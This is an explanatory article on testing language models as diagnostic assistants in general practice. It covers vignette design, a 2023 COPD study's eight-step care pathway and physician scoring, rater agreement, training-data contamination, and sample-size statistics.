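# Evaluating Language Models as Diagnostic Assistants in General Practice: Cases, Care Stages, Physician Scoring and Agreement

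## How a vignette study of a diagnostic assistant works

A vignette study of a diagnostic assistant tests a language model on written descriptions of patients. Researchers give the model a case, ask it the questions a doctor would face at that point, and have physicians score the answers. This is a common first test of models meant for clinical use because it puts no patient at risk and allows every model to be tested on the same cases.

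A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies. *Assessing the research landscape and clinical utility of large language models*, a review of medical uses, describes these models as predicting word fragments one after another until the response is complete. The model writes a diagnosis the same way it writes a letter, and the prose can be fluent even when the medicine is wrong, which is one reason someone with medical training has to read it.

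A vignette, or case, is a written description of a real or invented patient that serves as test material. It usually gives the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and test results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used unpublished cases based on actual patients, so that the model could not have seen them in training. They identify the format's main weakness as the fact that a clinician has already interviewed the patient and then selected and ordered the relevant facts, so a vignette tests reasoning but not the skill of gathering facts.

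### General practice and the care pathway

General practice differs from the hospital specialties in ways that affect the choice of test. *The European Definition* (Allen, Gay and colleagues, 2023), a consensus statement from WONCA Europe, the European society of family doctors, describes general practice as normally the first point of medical contact, dealing with all health problems whatever the patient's age or sex. The doctor follows patients over many years and often deals with several complaints at one visit. Much of the illness is early and undifferentiated, meaning that the symptoms do not yet fit a recognisable disease. A two-week cough is a typical example.

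Patients in general practice have not been selected beforehand, so serious disease is rarer among them than in a hospital, and the same finding implies a different probability of disease. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of patients with a certain lung disease and in 10% of patients without it. In a hospital clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the probability that a patient with the sign has it is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. In a practice where 2% have the disease, the probability is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. A model that suspects serious disease in everyone would score well on vignettes in which every patient is seriously ill, but would do harm in general practice. Allen and colleagues list protecting patients from unnecessary screening, testing and treatment among the family doctor's tasks, so an unnecessary scan counts as an error in this setting rather than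 as caution.

The care pathway is the ordered series of stages in a patient's care, from history and examination to diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. Many studies test only the diagnosis, but a study can also include separate questions for each stage and score each answer. Testing every stage suits general practice better, because much of the work comes after the diagnosis, with patients who come back.

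### Why the answers are free text

Early tests of medical models used multiple-choice examination questions, which a program can mark. High scores on these questions turned out to depend heavily on the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models questions from medical examinations and board preparation, first with the options and then without them. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall may come from questions that became ambiguous without their options, and some from the marking, which another language model did. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which compared the two formats as part of a test of longer consultations, also found that most of the models' accuracy came from exploiting the answer choices.

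Other studies found mixed effects of format. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems the cases of six real patients, mostly orthopaedic, both with answer options and in free text. The verdict changed with the format in 16 of the 42 pairs, with ten going from a fail with options to a pass in free text and six going the other way. For one patient with a degenerative disease of the neck, only one system passed with options, but all seven passed without them. The study's marking explains some of the contrast with the larger study, because a system that picked the right option through faulty reasoning still failed, which removes much of the help that a list gives. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested three small open models on vignettes about how urgently a patient needs care. Whether multiple choice improved or worsened the result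 depended on the model.

Free-text questions expose faults that multiple-choice answers hide, which is a better reason to use them than their difficulty. A general practitioner has no list of options and needs to know what the model would add, leave out or get wrong when it writes the advice itself. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM, made this case early. Clinicians checked the answers for missing content, possible harm and advice unsuited to some groups of patients, none of which multiple-choice accuracy measures.

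A rater, either a person or, nowadays, sometimes a model, has to judge the text and give it a score. Raters often compare the response with a reference answer that clinicians have fixed in advance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians saw a question, five answers from different models and the reference answer. They labelled each of the five correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Different wording was acceptable as long as the core medical meaning was preserved, and an answer too vague to judge counted as incorrect.

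All this measures only the model, and a doctor using the model may perform differently. In a study by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored a median of 76% on the vignettes, against 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the trials up to August 2026 and concluded that one cannot infer a benefit to doctors from a model's accuracy. A benefit to doctors does not guarantee a benefit to patients either. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, an assistant improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

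### The COPD study of 2023: cases and questions

*The Potential and Pitfalls of using a Large Language Model* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a July preprint from a team at the health-data company Pangaea Data, applied this design to a whole care pathway. It tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo. In one half of the work, the models had to find patients with a given disease in hospital records. The other half used vignettes about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways most often caused by smoking. COPD brings breathlessness and cough, with sudden worsenings that doctors call exacerbations.

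The team assembled 31 cases. They took some from published case reports and *British Medical Journal* teaching cases, and invented others based on the 2021 guidelines of the Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD), whose reports set the standard for diagnosing and treating COPD. They used the 2021 edition rather than a newer one so that the cases would match ChatGPT's training data, which ended in September 2021. Licensed physicians checked every case.

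In 23 of the cases the patient had COPD. Twelve were new diagnoses of varying severity, six were follow-up visits (three with poorly controlled symptoms) and five were exacerbations (three with pneumonia). The other eight patients had conditions that a doctor could confuse with COPD or that may precede it. Two had asthma, two had an overlap of asthma and COPD, and one had lung cancer. The last three were borderline cases, so the definition of COPD matters for the results. Doctors diagnose COPD with spirometry, a breathing test that measures how much air a person can blow out in the first second (FEV1) and in total (FVC). An FEV1/FVC ratio below 0.7, after a drug that opens the airways, indicates COPD. One borderline patient had pre-COPD, with symptoms or lung damage but normal spirometry. The other two had preserved ratio impaired spirometry (PRISm), in which the ratio is normal but other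 measurements are poor.

The team wrote 400 questions from these cases, about 13 per patient, each covering one stage, or "step", of an eight-step pathway through a general practice. The model's prompt contained only the question. A patient invented here to illustrate the steps is a 64-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day for forty years, coughs in the morning and gets breathless on the stairs.

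In step 1, the model proposes what to ask the patient about his history, including his smoking in pack-years, the number of packs smoked a day multiplied by the number of years. This man has 40 pack-years. In step 2, the model states what the doctor should expect to find on examining the lungs and heart, given that history. The model cannot examine anyone, so this step tests whether it can match findings to a history.

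The flowchart includes a step 3, but the text skips from step 2 to step 4. According to the description of step 4, a list of possible diagnoses may already be available by then, so one guess is that step 3 was for drawing up that list.

In step 4 the model recommends tests based on the history and examination or, if possible diagnoses are available, tests that would confirm or exclude each one. It also interprets chest X-rays, CT scans and spirometry from the written reports alone. In step 5 the model names the most likely disease from the history, examination and test reports, and explains which of the patient's features led to that diagnosis.

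Step 6 grades the disease after the diagnosis is certain. GOLD sorts patients into four stages by FEV1 as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. If the invented patient reaches 45%, he is in stage 3 (30% to 49%). The model must also give and justify a grade for breathlessness, a score on a symptom questionnaire (the COPD Assessment Test), the risk of exacerbations and a GOLD group from A to D. The group combines symptoms with the risk of exacerbations. In step 7, the model advises on lifestyle and drugs, taking account of what the patient already takes, and decides on vaccinations and long-term oxygen. In step 8, it sets the interval for follow-up and chooses the tests worth doing if the patient returns without complaints.

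The steps test different kinds of knowledge. Much of step 6 has a single correct answer that a rater can look up in the guideline, whereas two good doctors may well choose different drugs in step 7. Each question was a separate prompt, so a wrong diagnosis in step 5 could not affect the treatment in step 7 the way it would in a real consultation.

### How three physicians scored the answers

Three licensed physicians independently scored each of ChatGPT's 400 answers from 1 to 3 in four domains, for a total of 4,800 marks. The team then averaged the three physicians' marks in each domain. A condensed version of the scale follows.

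| Domain | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific correctness | Incorrect overall | Correct overall, with minor inaccuracies or out-of-date advice | Correct throughout and in line with the latest guidelines |
| Comprehension, retrieval and reasoning | At least two of the three wrong | One of the three wrong | All three right |
| Content | Highly inappropriate, harmful or incorrect content, or a highly relevant point missing | Nothing inappropriate, but some less important point missing | Nothing inappropriate and nothing relevant missing |
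| Bias | Strong evidence of bias | Possible evidence of bias | No evidence of bias |

Zhang and colleagues simplified this scheme from the one in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, in which clinicians answered twelve questions. Six of these covered comprehension, retrieval and reasoning, with separate questions about signs that each was done well and signs that it was done badly. Two more covered the extent and the likelihood of harm. The shorter scheme combines the six into one domain and mentions harm only in the description of the content domain. This makes scoring faster, which matters when three physicians have 400 answers to read. Google's researchers wrote the original scheme for answers to questions from the public, while Zhang and colleagues adapted it for advice to doctors.

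A top mark for scientific correctness requires agreement with the latest guidelines, but the team deliberately built its cases on the 2021 edition when the 2023 edition was already out. The 2023 edition merged groups C and D into group E, so a rater who applied this criterion literally would have to mark down an answer of "group D" that the 2021 edition supports. The main text does not make clear which edition the raters were to use, and it describes no reference answers for the 400 questions, which would have settled the matter.

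### Results

All three physicians gave the top mark of 3 for scientific correctness to 229 of the 400 answers (57.25%). They did the same for 299 answers (74.75%) on comprehension, retrieval and reasoning, 109 (27.25%) on content and 329 (82.25%) on absence of bias. A single 2 from one physician excludes an answer from these counts.

Content stands out because at least one physician found something missing, or something that should not have been there, in nearly three-quarters of the answers. The main text does not report how many of these answers scored 2 for a small omission and how many scored 1 for a dangerous statement, a difference that would matter a great deal to a practice considering the model.

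ChatGPT did better in steps 1 to 5 than in steps 6 to 8, though Zhang and colleagues give no figures by step in the main text. At every step, some answers left out pertinent medical information or contained factual mistakes, and the model occasionally made something up and presented opinion as fact. It could also recommend unnecessary tests in step 4 and unnecessary drugs in step 7. Both are serious faults in general practice, and a study that stopped at the diagnosis would have missed the unnecessary drugs.

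The comparison of ChatGPT with GPT-4 uses 25 questions from step 5. Physicians marked each answer right or wrong, and a right answer had to include the full primary diagnosis, with its complications, and any secondary diagnoses. GPT-4 got 19 right (76%) and ChatGPT 13 (52%). The abstract's statement that GPT-4 diagnoses accurately three times out of four is based on these 25 questions, which are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 89%.

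Zhang and colleagues attribute three of GPT-4's six errors to changes in terminology, particularly around pre-COPD and PRISm, that probably came after the model's training data ended. The case set contains exactly three patients with these conditions, so GPT-4 may have failed on all of them. The explanation is odd, though, because they had chosen their guideline edition to avoid this problem.

In the other three errors, GPT-4 named every correct diagnosis but also listed wrong ones as highly likely. (The preprint is inconsistent about whether there were three or four such answers, but only three fits the total.) The published criteria required only that the correct diagnoses be present, so these three answers would have passed and GPT-4 would have scored 22 out of 25, or 88%. The physicians evidently applied a stricter rule that was not in the published criteria, which lowered the score by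 twelve percentage points. The stricter rule was sensible, since a wrong diagnosis presented as likely leads to needless tests.

### Bias in an answer and bias in a rater

The word "bias" has two meanings in these studies. In the scoring table, it describes the answer. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* defines it as information that is inapplicable or inaccurate for a particular group of patients. An answer would be biased in this sense if it treated COPD as a disease of male smokers and so played it down in a woman who has cooked over a wood fire all her life.

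A biased rater consistently skews scores in one direction, whatever the answers contain. The simplest form of bias is severity, which means consistently marking lower than other raters do. Raters can also favour particular sources. Philipp and colleagues used language models as raters alongside physicians and found that four of five models marked their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. Physicians may prefer, for instance, advice that follows the customs of the country where they trained.

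Averaging three raters' scores reduces the effect of one severe rater, but not of a tendency all three share. This matters for the 82.25% figure, the best of the four, which is the share of answers in which none of the three physicians noticed bias. Bias is hard to notice in a single answer, because a recommendation can look reasonable until it is compared with what the model recommends for the same patient with a different sex or ethnic background. Zhang and colleagues describe no such comparison, so the high score is weak evidence that the answers were free of bias.

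### Gaps in the 2023 study

The study's most obvious limit is that it covers a single disease. All 31 patients had a lung condition or were at risk of one, and a model that answered "COPD" every time would have been right, or partly right, in most cases. Giving the same answer every time would rarely work so well in general practice. The study covers early, atypical and follow-up cases better than many studies of its time, but it includes no patient whose cough turns out to be harmless, and it cannot show how the model would perform with the unselected patients Allen and colleagues describe.

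GPT-4, the stronger model, answered only the 25 diagnosis questions, so the findings on history, tests, treatment and follow-up apply only to ChatGPT on GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are now outdated, and the percentages reflect their performance in early 2023. The team also didn't give doctors the same questions, so it is unclear whether 27.25% for content is poor or whether three strict raters would have scored any doctor similarly. Later studies have included doctors for comparison. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), eight physicians in Warsaw worked through a set of primary care cases in one supervised session, and other physicians evaluated the outputs.

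Zhang and colleagues mention "some variability" between their physicians but give no agreement coefficient in the main text. Philipp and colleagues report a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.612 between pairs of physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Without such a figure, a reader cannot tell whether all the physicians or only one found fault with each of the 171 answers that missed the top mark for scientific correctness. Zhang's team only averaged the marks for the vignettes, but took more care in the other half of its work, where two clinicians labelled each hospital record independently and a third helped adjudicate their disagreements.

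The model's consistency is also unknown. A language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Zhang and colleagues ran prompts five times for the hospital records and counted how often the result changed, but they report no repeated runs for the 400 questions.

In July 2024 the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* published a version of the work under nearly the same title. The abstract of *The potential and pitfalls of using a large language model* (2024) covers only the search for patients in hospital records, with Meta's LLaMA added as a third model. It omits the vignettes, the eight steps and the three physicians, so the preprint remains the source to cite for those results.

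## Choosing and writing the cases

### Which patients to include

A study can cover one disease in depth or sample the whole range of problems that general practitioners see. Zhang and colleagues chose one disease, COPD, and their 31 cases follow it from its earliest signs to its complications. A few of the cases test whether a model settles on a diagnosis too quickly. For example, one of the two asthma patients is a man with a long history of smoking, which suggests COPD, but he responds to a bronchodilator and his FEV1/FVC ratio is above 0.7. A broad sample would contain too few patients like him to show whether a model handles them reliably.

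The Warsaw study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, started from the number of patients that Poland's National Health Fund recorded under each diagnosis code in 2024, took the most common conditions and scaled their frequencies down to 150 cases. The cases have 127 different disease labels, at least 104 of which appear only once, so the results describe performance across many conditions but give almost no information about any one of them.

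Sampling by diagnosis leaves out patients who never get one. The Polish team excluded codes that record only a symptom, although general practitioners often see tiredness or dizziness that never turns into a named disease. Rare emergencies are left out too, because a condition that affects one patient in a thousand would get 0.15 of a case in a set of 150, which in practice means none.

Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, found a way to include emergencies while still reflecting how often each kind of case occurs. They drew 50,000 assessments at random from the 3.2 million made in a year by Germany's medical on-call service and used a computer to group similar ones. Each group of at least 30 assessments became one vignette, as did smaller groups made up entirely of emergencies. Each vignette is weighted by the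 size of its group. The 514 vignettes represent 96.8% of the sample, but they contain too many women, and doctors still need to review the text, which a language model wrote. The vignettes also describe a first contact with an urgent-care service, so a study of ordinary appointments would need other data.

Weighting cases by the share of patients they represent gives an estimate of how often a model would be right in practice. Suppose that 90 common cases represent 99% of patients and 10 dangerous cases represent the other 1%, and that a model gets 81 of the common cases and 4 of the dangerous ones right. Its plain score is 85%, and its weighted score is 89.5%. The weighted score is the better forecast, but the six missed dangerous cases barely lower it, so a study should report them separately.

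Without such data, researchers often rely on a clinician's sense of a normal day. For *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, one practising doctor picked 51 vignettes to resemble an on-call day in British primary care. Fourteen of the 51 were emergencies, which seems high even for an on-call list.

### Early, mixed and harmless illness

The cases should also vary in how the illness presents. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, warn that clinicians who invent cases tend to produce textbook presentations. (Much of the research on vignettes comes from testing symptom checkers, which are programs that ask patients about their complaints and suggest a diagnosis or how soon to seek care.) One remedy is to write borderline cases on purpose. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* took this approach and covered three conditions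 in reproductive health with 24 vignettes each.

Early illness is hard to score because, as *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* points out, a first visit may have more than one defensible answer until test results arrive. Some researchers drop such cases. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* began with 45 published vignettes and removed three that had no distinct diagnosis and twelve that had no examination or laboratory findings. This makes scoring easier, but it excludes the patients about whom a doctor has the least information.

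Many patients also have several illnesses at once. Of the 150 Polish cases, 119 name a second condition. One way to measure the effect of a second illness is to write each case with and without it and compare the scores. The University of California, San Francisco's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) describes a study of doctors in which John Peabody's team wrote cases this way. Each of four diseases, including COPD, had a simple version and a version with high blood pressure or high cholesterol as well.

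Finally, the set needs cases where the right answer is reassurance or waiting. Painter and colleagues cite studies in which symptom checkers often sent people to a doctor for complaints they could have managed at home. A waiting case still needs a full reference answer, including safety netting, which means telling the patient which new or worsening symptoms mean they should come back.

### Where the cases come from

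Published case reports are the easiest source, and they come with a diagnosis. However, they may already be in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Zhang and colleagues used such reports, and one they cite, on work-related COPD, dates from 2015, six years before ChatGPT's training data ended. Public vignette collections have the same problem. The 45 vignettes used in *Importance of Patient History* had been public since 2015, and *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* put all 400 of its vignettes online so that others could repeat the work. This is good practice, but it makes the set less useful for testing any model trained afterwards.

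Measuring how much contamination inflates scores is hard. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases that patients and doctors had discussed in online medical communities since January 2023. They compared each model's score on the whole set with its score on cases posted after its training data ended, or after its release if that date was unknown. Of the 38 models, 32 did worse on the later cases, though the largest drop was only 3.99%. Because the whole set includes the later cases, this comparison understates the difference between earlier and later cases.

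Models may do worse on newer cases because they have memorised older ones, or because they lack recent medical knowledge. When Yan and colleagues let six models look up medical sources for cases from January 2026, all six improved. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, matching its score on the whole set, while GPT-5.2 recovered only a little of its loss. They didn't let the models look up sources for the older cases, so the two causes can't be separated.

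Simply rewording public cases may do little to correct for contamination. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, 2025) tested models on public diagnostic questions and on two kinds of altered ones. GPT-5 averaged 73.8% on the originals and 74.3% on questions reworked by an earlier method. On new cases with misleading details, such as a patient's wrong guess at the diagnosis, it scored 67.7%. The new cases were unfamiliar and deliberately harder, so the drop does not measure contamination.

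Real records contain patients a case writer might not invent, and researchers can choose them for a purpose. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used patients whose urgency had been misjudged, as documented in reports to the authorities. But records have gaps. In an earlier study by Peabody's team, according to UCSF, doctors' notes correctly recorded the patient's second illness in only 27% of cases. A vignette based on such notes could omit the illness that made the case complicated.

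Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) built cases from patients' own words in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*. They took 45 posts from a forum where people ask doctors for advice, matched the mix of symptoms to what people enter into symptom checkers, and corrected little beyond spelling and units. Lay people, symptom checkers and language models all judged urgency more accurately on these posts than on a standard set written by clinicians. The ranking of the best tools also changed, which matters to anyone choosing between models. For lay people and symptom checkers, the results on the standard set came from earlier studies, so some of the difference may have other causes. A GP's assistant will usually get a doctor's summary rather than a forum post, so cases in a doctor's wording suit it better, provided they are worded like real, hurried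 notes.

Newly written cases avoid contamination as long as they stay private, and the writers can include whatever the study needs. The writers should not work for the company whose product is being tested. Painter and colleagues raise the risk of this conflict of interest, and the Polish study avoided it by using outside clinicians. A practical compromise is to take the outline of a case from real records, have a clinician write a new version, publish a few examples, and keep the rest private for testing later models.

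### Writing a case in layers

The Polish team wrote each case in three layers: an opening complaint of one or two sentences, a set of facts that the patient reveals only when asked, and a reference answer that only the scorers see. The table below applies this layout to an invented patient with a two-week cough, a common complaint in general practice.

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening complaint | "I've had this cough for two weeks and it's keeping me awake. I think I need antibiotics." |
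| Facts released on request | Woman of 38, teacher, never smoked, no other illnesses, medicines or allergies. Started with a sore throat and runny nose. A little clear phlegm, no blood. No fever since the third day, no chest pain, no breathlessness, no weight loss. Temperature 36.8 °C, pulse 76, oxygen saturation 98%, chest clear. No tests so far. |
| Withheld reference answer | Most likely diagnosis: acute bronchitis after a cold. Acceptable alternatives: cough after a viral infection, whooping cough. Tests: none now. Treatment: explanation and simple relief, no antibiotics. Return if breathless, feverish again, coughing blood or still coughing after four weeks. Must consider: pneumonia. |

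The layout suits a study that scores each stage separately, because one file can supply all the questions. For the history question the model gets only the complaint, and for the question about tests it also gets the history and examination. The case deliberately includes the patient's request for antibiotics because it can lead a model to agree with the patient.

Most of the work goes into the middle layer, much of which lists things the patient does not have. Details such as "no blood" and "no weight loss" allow a model to rule out serious disease, and without them a request for more tests may be reasonable. Writers cannot foresee every question, so the case also needs a rule for unexpected ones. In the Polish study, the simulated patient replied that the case information did not settle the question. Researchers testing symptom checkers have instead told the people who enter the cases to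 make assumptions, for example that the patient does not smoke and takes no medicines. The Polish rule is safer because such assumptions may contradict the case.

The patient's wording also needs care. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of a patient who describes radiating pain as "an electric shock running down my arm". They invented characters to vary the style of their cases, but used only features such as each character's vocabulary and clarity. Other details can hint at the diagnosis, as when a patient mentions being a miner and so gives the model a clue to a disease caused by dust.

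### Agreeing on the reference answer

Case writers often start with a disease and invent a patient who has it. That disease may not be the best diagnosis for the case they wrote, especially if it is rare, since rare diseases share many symptoms with common ones. Painter and colleagues therefore question whether a rare disease should come first in the reference answer, even for a case written to represent it.

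El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, tested how often GPs agree with the answers written for vignettes. A group of GPs linked to the Royal College of General Practitioners had written 139 vignettes, each with three diagnoses in order of likelihood and a level of urgency. Three other GPs then read the vignettes without the answers. Their first choices matched the College's most likely diagnosis in only 52%, 58% and 53% of the vignettes, and the kappa for agreement with the College was 0.35. When any of the three listed diagnoses counted, each GP gave a correct one for about 80% of the vignettes.

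The College group sent 32 of the 139 patients to urgent care, and the three GPs sent 45, 38 and 83. Some of the gap between the College and the GPs comes from the instructions. The College based urgency on the most likely diagnosis, while El-Osta and colleagues asked the GPs to base it on the most serious one. But all three GPs had the same instructions, so these don't explain the differences among them. When the team merged all the answers into a new reference, the symptom checker under test scored significantly better than it had against the original.

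The Polish team resolved disagreements about its cases before testing. The case author and two other clinicians reviewed every field of every case, and a field passed only if all three accepted it. Otherwise, the author revised the field and the review started again. Requiring unanimity is strict, but one of the three reviewers had written the answer, and the other two only had to accept it, which is easier than reaching it independently. It's better to have reviewers write down their own answers first, as El-Osta's GPs did, and only then show them the author's version.

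A strict threshold can also remove cases on which good doctors differ. Evaluators can instead keep these cases and accept a range of answers. Painter and colleagues describe a patient with ear pain whose reference answer is to see a GP within three weeks. A tool that recommends seeing a pharmacist within a week does not match this answer, but its advice is safe. For the same reason, the Polish cases list acceptable alternative diagnoses beside the main one.

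### When reference answers go out of date

A reference answer that was right when the team wrote it can become wrong when guidelines change. Zhang and colleagues used the 2021 COPD guidelines, which was fair to a model trained up to that year. But a practice deciding whether to use the model in 2023 needed to know whether its advice met the 2023 guidelines.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 made errors on pre-COPD and PRISm because the names changed after its training. If so, the physicians must have marked it against labels newer than its training data. Each reference answer should give the guideline edition, the date of its last review and any older names for the condition, so that raters can tell an outdated name from a wrong diagnosis. The prompt can also name the edition, unless the study is meant to test whether the model knows the current one.

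Someone has to check a set of cases before it is used again. Yan and colleagues automated part of this by comparing each piece of a doctor's advice with guidelines and published research, and discarding the whole case if any piece contradicted the evidence. A clinician can do the same by hand for a few hundred cases, starting with the stages that depend most on guidelines, such as grading and treatment.

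### Language and national practice

Whether an answer is good can depend on the country. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, clinicians based the reference answers on British guidance, and the team noticed that tools from other countries sometimes gave advice that did not fit it. Such a tool may lose marks for advice that is right in its home country. The reference answers should fit local rules and conditions where doctors will use the model, including which drugs they can prescribe and how soon a patient can get a scan.

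Cases therefore need more than translation. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, a study of young doctors in Japan, used translated American vignettes for diseases chosen by how common they were in Japan. Language can also affect how well the models perform. The Polish team cites an earlier study of translated vignettes in which some models did worse in Polish than in English and others did about equally well in both. A ranking of models based on English cases may therefore not hold in another language.

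### How many cases are enough

There is no agreed number of cases for these evaluations. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* reports that earlier evaluations of symptom checkers used between 3 and 400 vignettes. Zhang and colleagues had 400 questions, but they came from 31 patients. Answers about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, because a detail that causes an error in one answer may cause another in the next. A second answer about the same patient therefore adds less information than an answer about a new patient would.

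Statisticians express this loss as the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of questions per case and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers within a case. Here m is 400 / 31, or about 12.9. Zhang and colleagues do not report ρ. If we assume it is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11.9 × 0.2, or about 3.4, and the 400 questions carry as much information as 400 / 3.4, or about 118, independent ones. The table shows how the result changes with ρ, using the 57.25% of answers that all three physicians gave full marks for scientific correctness.

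| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of questions | 95% interval for 57.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 52% to 62% |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 251 | 51% to 63% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 183 | 50% to 64% |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 118 | 48% to 66% |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 58 | 44% to 70% |

Even these figures may be optimistic, because similar questions recur across patients, such as which vaccines to give someone with COPD. A model that gets such a question wrong for one patient will probably get it wrong for most of the others.

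Adding questions about the same patients helps very little. With ρ at 0.2, doubling the number of questions to 800 raises the effective number only from 118 to 134, and with 31 patients it can never exceed 155 (31 / 0.2). Spreading the original 400 questions over 100 patients gives an effective number of 250. The number of patients also limits very large automated sets. In *Demo*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate 3.2 million prompts from 518 invented patients. At the same ρ, these would be equivalent to about 2,590 independent prompts for estimating an average score. Many versions of one patient are useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a model's advice changes with the patient's sex.

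The headline scores on the diagnosis questions are imprecise because there were only 25 questions. GPT-4 answered 19 correctly (76%), with a 95% interval of 57% to 89% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. ChatGPT answered 13 correctly, with an interval of 33% to 70%. If GPT-4 had answered 76 of 100 questions correctly, its interval would have been 67% to 83%. A team that wants a separate result for each care stage needs enough patients at every stage, since a score near 50% on 31 patients is uncertain by about 18 points either way.

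Once it has results, a team can estimate ρ from them or avoid the formula. The Polish team drew whole cases at random from its set, with replacement, recalculated the scores, and did this 10,000 times. The spread of those scores gives a confidence interval that accounts for having several answers to the same case.

### Vignettes and real practice

Researchers were testing whether written cases reflect real care long before language models existed. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), trained actors made unannounced visits to 20 doctors at two American clinics for veterans and reported what the doctors did. The doctors also answered written vignettes that matched the actors' eight cases. They met 76.2% of the quality criteria when scored from the actors' reports, 71.0% from the vignettes and 65.6% from their own records of the visits.

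*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody, 2004) repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites and found almost the same pattern, with scores of 73% for the actors, 68% for the vignettes and 63% for the records. It also reported that the vignettes measured unnecessary care accurately. In both studies the doctors scored about five points lower on vignettes than with actors, so a study that compares a model with doctors on vignettes may understate what the doctors can do.

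The averages were close, but an individual doctor's vignette score may be a poor guide to that doctor's practice. In *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, primary care doctors in seven Chinese cities saw an actor posing as a patient and later worked through the same case on a computer. On a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement, agreement was 0.37 for history taking, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for tests. Only 146 of the 720 visits had a matching computer score, so the figures come from a small and possibly unusual part of the sample. Still, they suggest that vignettes estimate a group's average better than they rank its members.

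The gap between performance on written cases and performance in practice has a different cause for language models than for doctors. A doctor may know the right answer but not act on it when busy. Time pressure doesn't affect a model this way, but its answers depend on how well someone has described the patient, and in a vignette a clinician has already done that carefully.

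## Testing each stage of the care pathway

A general practitioner learns the facts of a case gradually and makes decisions along the way. To test a model on those decisions, the case writer divides the vignette into stages and releases the facts in the order a doctor would learn them.

### Dividing the consultation

The table divides a consultation with the invented smoker from the COPD example into eight stages. At each stage the model also receives everything in the rows above.

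| Stage | New information | Question |
|---|---|---|
| History | Man of 64: "I get out of breath on the stairs." | What would you ask him, and why? |
| Examination | A pack a day for forty years. Coughs up phlegm every morning. No blood, no weight loss, no chest pain. | What would you examine, and what would you look for? |
| Tests | Quiet breath sounds, normal heart sounds, no ankle swelling, oxygen saturation 94%. | Which tests, if any, would you arrange now? |
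| Diagnosis | FEV1/FVC 0.58 after a bronchodilator, FEV1 45% of the expected value. Chest X-ray clear. | What is the most likely diagnosis, and what else is still possible? |
| Severity | The diagnosis is COPD. He stops for breath after about 100 metres. Two exacerbations last year. | How severe is it, and by which guideline? |
| Treatment | GOLD stage 3, group E. He takes no medicines and still smokes. | What would you advise and prescribe? |
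| Referral | He has used his inhaler correctly for three months and is no better. | Does he need to see anyone else, and how soon? |
| Follow-up | A lung specialist has seen him, changed his inhaler and sent him back. | When would you see him again, and what would you check? |

Later rows reveal the answers to earlier ones. The spirometry result shows that a breathing test was worth ordering, and the last row shows that the patient needed a referral. The researcher therefore has to ask each question in a separate session, or record the model's answer before sending the next row and ignore any later revisions.

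A question's wording can leak answers too. "Which inhaler would you start?" reveals that the treatment includes an inhaler, and "Which tests would you order?" implies that some test is needed, so the table adds "if any". Real records also leak answers, because people who already knew the outcome wrote parts of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* by cutting off each patient's record at the moment of the decision.

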